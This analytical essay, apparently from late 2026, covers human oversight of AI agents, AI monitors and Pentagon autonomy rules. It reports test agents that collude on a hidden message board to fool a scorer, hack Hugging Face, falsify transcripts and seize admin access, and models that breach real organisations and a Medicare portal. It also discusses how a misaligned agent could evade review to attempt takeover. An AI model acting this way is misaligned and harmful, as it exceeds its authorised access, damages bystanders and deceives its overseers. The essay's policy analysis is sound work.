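Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the 2025 proposal to ban fully autonomous agents, and Passi co-wrote the interview study of developers.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system becomes more capable, its operator has less to do, so she gets less practice and knows less about what is happening. But her employer still expects her to take over when the system fails, which is the hardest part of the job.

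The operator can lose both skill and situation awareness. A developer who seldom writes code may get worse at spotting faults in it, and a beginner who relies on agents may never learn to. Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what that implies, and a developer who only watches while the agent plans, edits and tests can lose it within an afternoon.

Mitchell and colleagues base much of this argument on other people's research, including studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill. The study of doctors who became worse at finding tumours without AI is consistent with these findings. The evidence on coding agents is thinner and consists largely of interviews and developers' own accounts. The paper also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but writing an essay is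 very different from supervising an agent.

Their own main claim concerns a potential problem with training. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. Suppose an agent could describe a risky change either at length, mentioning a doubtful assumption, or briefly and confidently. A tired user would approve the short description more readily. If the developer counts that approval as success, training rewards short, confident descriptions, and the next user has even less reason to look closely. A model might also learn which failures users rarely detect and hide its misbehaviour among them.

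Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues have not measured the whole loop. Developers are also moving towards training on feedback from other AI systems, which could weaken the loop. Mitchell and colleagues consider this a further problem, because human feedback then corrects less.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which gives the objection some support. But users have also adapted by turning off the approval prompts, which weakens oversight.

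### Whether oversight rules shift the blame

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot do what the policies ask, which makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who checks its decisions. If the system then wrongly denies someone a benefit, the agency and the vendor can blame that official, even if she had two minutes for the case and no way to see how the system reached its answer.

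Green proposes relying on institutions more than on individual reviewers. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

Others have since called for evidence too. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) accepts that people are unreliable monitors but would keep them where someone has proved that they prevent harm in that case. The article in The Parliament Magazine proposes compulsory tests of human oversight. The final Act requires competent overseers, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

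The AI Act's fines and the Amsterdam ruling on Uber also partly solve the problem of blame, by keeping responsibility with the company. The problem is further from being solved for coding agents, because a developer who clicks "approve" has authorised the command, whether or not she understood it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the burden of oversight currently falls almost entirely on users.

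Green's argument is strongest against an agency that uses a reviewer as an excuse to adopt a bad system. Removing the reviewer wouldn't necessarily help, since the system would be just as flawed and nobody would be there to catch even the obvious mistakes.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction, meaning small obstacles that make a reviewer think. For example, she might have to record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state the assumption her approval depends on. The evidence for friction comes mostly from people using AI advice rather than supervising agents. Users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, so a vendor that adds friction could lose customers.

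Any extra effort must also fall on approving an action rather than on refusing it. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. California's duty to corroborate makes approval harder.

A firm could also schedule breaks, have reviewers alternate between supervising agents and doing the same work by hand, and have them practise regularly without AI. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% later, which is a good reason to try breaks, although Anthropic did not test them. But breaks can only restore the attention people started with, and testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. The case for practising without AI rests mainly on older research into automation, and Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of it with coding agents.

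A firm can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in the agent's output, similar to the "forced error" mode in Spain's guide to Article 14. Reviewers who miss several can take a break or retrain. The test measures review quality directly, but it is also workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to rate employees.

Anthropic's solution was to have software do most of the reviewing. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless users had chosen another default. The company has since said it will extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps. The software's check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked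 for read-only access to billing data, and the check stopped the agent when it tried to get a role with full administrative control.

The safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of those examples, down from 12%. This is probably better than having people approve actions without paying attention. But relying on the check means that one AI system supervises another from the same company, and the two could share a blind spot or, in the worst case, a misaligned goal. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

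Researchers, companies and officials convened by Singapore in May 2026 recommend requiring human decisions only at set checkpoints, which would depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between checkpoints, people could monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help with oversight. An agent would gain autonomy as it showed it was reliable.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could make the workload manageable. In Anthropic's data on customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month would need 80 approvals, or about four per working day, which is few enough for a person to consider each one properly. The share could be higher in other fields, since nearly half of the actions in the data were in software engineering, where developers can undo many mistakes.

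The evidence for checkpoints is mostly that several companies have built similar systems, rather than that accidents have fallen. Giving agents more autonomy after a good record also carries risks. A thousand correct file edits are little evidence of how an agent will handle payments, and a misaligned agent that behaves well until people trust it would gain autonomy at every stage. The Singapore recommendations explicitly exclude agents that pursue misaligned goals while working as engineered.

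### Why weak review fails against both risks

A misaligned agent attempting a takeover might need a person to approve only a few steps, such as a change to the monitoring software or a new administrator account. A reviewer who, late in a session, catches only one in 20 dangerous commands is a small obstacle, especially if the agent can choose when to ask for approval. Checkpoints would help, but not if reversibility alone determines which actions need them. Granting access looks reversible because an administrator can revoke it in seconds, but the agent may have copied itself elsewhere by then.

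Weak review fails against disempowerment because the reviewer lets through ordinary choices without considering them. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month and 80 of them go to a person, the agent still makes the other 9,920. Asking people to approve plans looks more promising than asking them to approve commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they still form their own views about what the agent should do. Plan approval offers less protection against takeover, because a misaligned agent can present an acceptable plan and then depart from it. Catching that requires a check on the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.

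Loss of skill makes both problems worse. Developers who no longer understand their own code are less likely to notice a hidden change in it. They also have less power to refuse what the agent proposes, because they may no longer be able to do the work without it.

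## The 2026 break-ins by agents under test

An approval prompt protects people only if the agent cannot proceed without approval. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, even though OpenAI had intended to keep the agents off the internet. Anthropic then found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In September, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its models had entered a portal of Medicare, the country's national health insurance system.

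### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

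Many of the agents had impossible tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks. One agent gave up on solving its task honestly and found a way to leave messages for others, although OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

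Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent got its answer, so they were trying to find other runs of the test on Hugging Face that might show how this check worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

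Many agents recognised that attacking a real company was outside their task and wrong, but joined in anyway because they thought it would help the group. Some refused. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as permission.

The finding about motive relies on the reasoning that agents wrote down as they worked, which may be incomplete. But even agents that wanted to falsify the records of their actions seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which makes the written reasoning more credible. The investigation was also narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

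### Warnings since May

The behaviour had started in training. Agents began leaving one another messages on 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed signs of both in late May, but when the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board. Staff rebuilt the crashed service, which happened to erase the messages. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

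Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The basic failure was OpenAI's decision about where to use its existing monitoring software, which read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done.

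### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests used an environment run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic. Claude was instructed to break into fictional targets and told that it had no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and it often mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

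The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, decided that it was still in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic says this may be a sign that more advanced models behave better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite, since a highly capable research model was responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

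In the Medicare case, an OpenAI model had to find out how much public money went on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that when the model had trouble finding the figures, it entered non-public parts of a government system, where it ran commands, read internal files and saved files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

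In every case the developer's own training or testing was under way, and no customer was using the agent:

| Incident | Where the agents were running | Unauthorised access | Developer noticed | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's internal security tests | From 10 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July |
| Three organisations | Irregular's test environment, for Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July |
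| Medicare portal | OpenAI's internal training and evaluation | 18 June | August | 10 September |

Australia did not hear of the Medicare breach for 84 days. The news then came in an email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without that email. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach hadn't noticed its models' break-ins either.

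### Whether the limits would have applied

The EU AI Act's oversight duty for deployers would probably not have applied to any of these tests. Neither a hacking exercise nor a question about medicine spending is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act excludes most testing before release. The exclusion is less clear for tests of models already on sale, but OpenAI didn't intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

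At OpenAI, one team saw the warning signs in May, and other people had to decide in July whether the tests could resume. A named overseer with access to both groups' information and the power to stop the runs might still have prevented the attack.

Mitchell and colleagues' ban on fully autonomous agents comes closest to covering these cases, because it applies during development. Under their table of levels, OpenAI would not have been allowed to build the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the wording of the ban allows agents that stay within predefined constraints. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and believed it would contain the agents, so the company could have thought it was complying until they got out. A ban of this kind needs someone to test the constraints before an agent runs inside them.

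A prompt asking a person to approve outside access would have done little to stop the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they did not wait for anyone to open a connection. An approval gate would have had to be a barrier that they could not get around, as the isolated environment was supposed to be. Anthropic and Irregular had no reason to assign a reviewer to a connection that they thought did not exist. A gate might have helped most in the Medicare case. A reviewer would probably have let the model read a government statistics site, but could have refused when it tried to run commands there, provided that the gate required a second approval at that point.

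Even a well-placed review gate would need fast reviewers. The agents produced an average of roughly ten messages and files a minute, around the clock for five days. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that the speed and volume of agents' work often make detailed human supervision impossible, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

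Procurement terms bind a supplier in its dealings with a customer. Hugging Face and the Australian government were bystanders to these tests, so a clause about how a customer may use an agent would not have protected them. The contract between a developer and its testing company is more promising. If Anthropic had required Irregular to prove before each test that the machines were offline, the check might have exposed the open connection. A large buyer could also require its suppliers to run internal tests safely, but it would need a way to inspect their laboratories.

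### Evidence about takeover

The Hugging Face case resembles the cloud-company story in several ways. Agents obtained access nobody had granted them, took control of some of their own developer's machines, and tried to alter records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. These were small attempts to fool the automatic scorer, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But oversight rules depend on logs, and a false entry can mislead an investigator even if it was meant for the scorer.

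The case also shows the risk of treating harmful actions as independent accidents, as the illustrative calculation for a firm's agent did. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. After another agent confirmed that it worked, hundreds more switched to the attack. A reviewer who missed the first breach would soon have faced hundreds of agents repeating it.

None of this was a lasting loss of control. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running. By the morning of 12 July the attack was subsiding, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators identified. That this had little to do with human intervention is somewhat troubling. OpenAI later stopped the remaining ExploitGym runs and locked away the research model's weights, the numbers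 that make up a trained model.

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Calling it a warning shot is easier to defend than predicting that it might be the last. Anthropic describes its own cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That seems fair for the open internet connection, but less so for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the company was real.

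The break-ins provide little evidence about disempowerment. The agents weren't doing work that made an institution less dependent on people, and nobody had asked them to decide who should get a loan or how a state should spend its money. The same attacks could have happened in an economy that still ran almost entirely on human labour. OpenAI's search for other incidents is slightly more relevant. Its models have helped review about 50 petabytes of data, far more than people could read, so people learn about AI failures largely through other AI systems.

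### The pauses and the terms for resuming

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each kind of work resume once that work met new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have critical hacking abilities.

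OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Before going ahead, the company wanted to study its models' behaviour in smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It now also requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates models with tools, if they are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a minor part in the attack. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

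That is a good rule because the activity stops if nobody can decide. California's duty to corroborate has the same advantage, but it is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The new safeguards didn't prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after barring internet access and having teams of agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's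 actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI set these conditions itself and decided when it had met them. An outsider could check whether a monitor is running, but the condition "more evidence of alignment" has no threshold to check against. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. In a post a week later, it promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on vendors, but did not say what had to be in place before the tests could restart.

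OpenAI seems to have become faster at telling those affected. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that real-time monitoring had let the company alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to make companies liable for hacking by their agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* gives its main terms. The bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an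 agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

As MeriTalk describes it, the bill applies whether or not a company has released the agent, so it could cover a laboratory's own tests. OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case, and it almost certainly knew its agents could hack, because it was measuring that ability. A prosecutor would ask why these tests lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere. OpenAI could answer that the isolated environment was a reasonable safeguard and that the agents got past it through flaws nobody knew about. The warnings in May would weaken that defence. Anthropic's case would be harder to judge, because Irregular ran the environment and Anthropic's staff thought the machines were offline.

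The bill would make careless testing more costly and let each company choose its safeguards, without capping autonomy or requiring a person to watch an agent. This suits a field where nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, but courts would have to decide what is "reasonable" after the damage has happened.

Customers that run agents could also be liable as operators. The law firm Dickinson Wright's commentary *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause may shift the cost of a lawsuit to the customer, which would reduce the developer's incentive to build a safer agent.

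Liability could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old records it could have left alone, and executives who faced prison might hesitate to order such a search. A duty to report incidents would partly solve this problem, especially with penalties for concealment. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI has said it would support such a rule.

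Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November 2026, the date of Dickinson Wright's commentary. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July, is a separate bill. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

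## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The US military has had a written rule on autonomy in its weapons since 2012, long before companies sold AI agents. Human Rights Watch says the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy. The current version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023). The department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, uses the weapons and enforces the rule.

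The directive is designed to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. These are attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target.

### Three kinds of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator decides, however advanced or simple the software is:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on the aircraft a pilot chose is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself.
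- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operator can step in and stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop. A human in the loop here need not approve every action, because an operator may select a whole group of targets at once. It must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. If the operator tells a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects the targets, which makes it autonomous.

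In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones she selects and time the shot, as long as she decides which targets to attack.

### A deliberately flexible standard

The design of all these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls it "a flexible term" because the right level differs between weapons, types of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

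Judgement covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a commander may exercise enough of it by choosing the area, time and kind of target, without controlling the weapon manually or seeing each target before the attack.

The rule also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request further input. Trained operators must have controls they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions off. Testing must be realistic, account for an enemy who adapts, and check for unanticipated behaviour.

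### An imagined drone under review

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding (putting them into operational use). A drone that destroys enemy radar vehicles, for example, may or may not need this review, depending on how the army intends to use it.

| Version of the drone | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks one radar vehicle on her screen and the drone flies into it | Semi-autonomous | No |
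| The drone searches an area and attacks any radar vehicle of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same, but the operator can call off an attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The drone shoots down missiles in a sudden attack on a staffed base, and the operator can call it off | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The drone searches an area and only jams the radars | Autonomous | No |

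The fourth version is exempt because it defends people against objects when there is little time to react. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. The fifth is exempt because jamming is neither lethal nor physically destructive.

If the army chooses the second version, three people must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, for example by having a commander set the search area, the duration and the radar model before each launch. The design must account for risks to non-targets, such as a civilian weather radar. The officials also need test plans and a preliminary legal review.

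In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials need to see results rather than plans. The drone must have performed well under realistic conditions, possibly including decoys, and its operators must have adequate training. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended, and lawyers must have completed their review.

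If the army later wants to send the drone after trucks in a city, the new targets and surroundings would probably require both reviews again. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but the ordinary testing and legal requirements still apply.

Nobody in this process has to require human approval for each strike. If a commander launches 50 drones, one decision can cover 50 attacks. If the software mistakes something else for a radar in 2% of attacks, one of the 50 would hit the wrong object on average. Several might make the same mistake, because all the drones run the same software. Safety then depends mostly on testing and on how carefully the commander chose the area.

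### Permission after review

The directive sets up a review procedure and does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service says so explicitly because some news reports had claimed otherwise. The directive allows even a weapon that hunts people without supervision, if the officials approve it. Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons is therefore stricter than the Pentagon's rule.

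Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe how the military has operated so far, but the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and its category of autonomous weapons would make little sense if it did.

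### Human Rights Watch and the officials

Human Rights Watch wants the United States to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and all weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides, and that officials can waive the reviews.

It also criticises changes made in 2023. The aim in the old version was to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the standard in the new one is "sufficient confidence". The revision also removed several references to "control". An unnamed Pentagon official replied that the word had caused confusion about how control differs from judgement, and that the requirement for human judgement remained.

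Human Rights Watch also worries that the new definition of an unintended engagement no longer covers unintended harm to civilians from an attack on the intended target. The official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. The text partly supports that claim, since it explicitly includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

In the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, defended the revision as a way to lead in safety as well as in developing new systems. The US government has also argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Michael Horowitz, the former official in charge of the update, told NOTUS that his team wrote the directive to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to prioritise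 reliability.

That trust has some basis. A weapon that picks the wrong target may kill the soldiers who launched it, so commanders have a strong reason to test it. They have less reason to worry about errors that mainly harm foreign civilians, who have no part in the review.

The public cannot tell whether the senior officials who review these weapons have ever rejected one. In 2019, more than six years after the rule's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked again in 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

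Congress has since required the department to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report annually until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and disclose waivers.

### Cyber agents and systems that are not weapons

The directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon. Human Rights Watch adds that the directive doesn't bind the CIA or the police.

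The exclusion of cyberspace matters most for takeover. If the Pentagon had been running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, the directive would not have applied to them. The same is true of the agent in the cloud-company story, which needed only computers and network access. A military AI system that manages supplies or communications could also gain extensive access without being a weapon.

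The directive has useful safeguards against takeover for the armed systems it does cover, including protection against tampering, limits on time and area, procedures for switching functions off, and quick reprogramming. But a system that behaves well only during testing could still pass the reviews.

The rule also has a gap for software that advises on targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the Pentagon is building a network of AI agents to give commanders faster information. If such an agent recommends a target and an officer approves it, the missile fired at that target counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

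How much the officer's approval means depends on the time and information available. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is an average of one attack every 86 seconds, although many officers presumably worked in parallel. Early in the same war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled a military facility in data that was reportedly outdated. These reports don't establish that AI chose the school. But an officer who checks a recommendation against the same outdated data that produced it will repeat the error, just as a manager in California can confirm a false accusation by rereading faulty scanner records.

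### Pressure to delegate more

The Pentagon's newer plans give people a smaller role. According to the Bloomberg report, the department revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. A chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which people initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine does not replace the directive, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Still, the doctrine's reasoning closely matches what Kulveit and colleagues predict about competition between states.

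Senator Joni Ernst said at a Senate hearing in May that the Pentagon wanted to increase the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. She thought the Pentagon had not foreseen this pace when it wrote the directive. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the framework "absolutely needs updating" and expected it to change more often in future.

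President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS. It was unclear in early December whether the department had done so. Some Democrats in Congress fear that the update will weaken human involvement. Tan (2026) proposes keeping the existing definitions but updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

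On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A 30 November memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a candidate for commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the memo suggests that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

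The memo describes the command's mission as building uncrewed systems quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. The command has reason to let drones choose their own targets, because one pilot per drone becomes expensive when an army wants thousands of them, and an enemy can jam the radio link. Still, the command would not necessarily lead to more autonomous weapons, since a soldier can steer a drone remotely.

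### The audit of ten AI projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon applies its principles for "responsible AI". Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 uses of AI across the department. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including some that identify targets automatically.

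KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

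The survey tested compliance with these tenets, which come from a 2021 memo, and not with Directive 3000.09. Ten projects are also too few to represent 378. Identifying a risk can be a good sign, because it means someone checked for it. The three officials who didn't know about monitoring are a greater concern, because without monitoring, a fault that appears only in combat may go unnoticed.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the department's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI strategy. Under the directive, officials conducting a senior review must check that an AI weapon is consistent with that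 strategy, so they are relying partly on unfinished guidance.

The department accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the staffing problem and give the council a charter, but had not carried them out by 22 October. The division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganisation. In a January speech, Hegseth said moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment".

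### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could turn part of the policy into law through the annual defence authorisation bill. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS. It would also bar the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

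The nuclear provision is the clearest limit in the draft bill because it names one decision that AI may not make. But it would not stop a president who has only a few minutes to decide from following an AI system's assessment. The provision on planning attacks is looser, since the bill does not specify how much judgement is appropriate. The bill's main advantage over the directive is that a defence secretary could not revise or cancel it alone.

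The bill has moved slowly. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June. The draft would restrict autonomy but also encourage it, by authorising a separate command for autonomous systems. A vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July. The House passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

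Huber (2026) notes in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* that Congress was still negotiating the bill's final text on 28 November. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. In *Defense Readout* (2026), Greenberg Traurig expects Senator Jack Reed, who has called for clearer limits on military AI, to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. If the bill fails, he could revive the provisions.

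### What the Pentagon can secure by policing itself

No regulator can fine the Pentagon for breaking the directive, whereas European authorities can fine companies under the AI Act. The officials who approve a weapon work for the defence secretary, who wants autonomous systems sooner. One of them, the under secretary for research and engineering, is also responsible for developing new technology, and his office now includes the understaffed responsible AI division.

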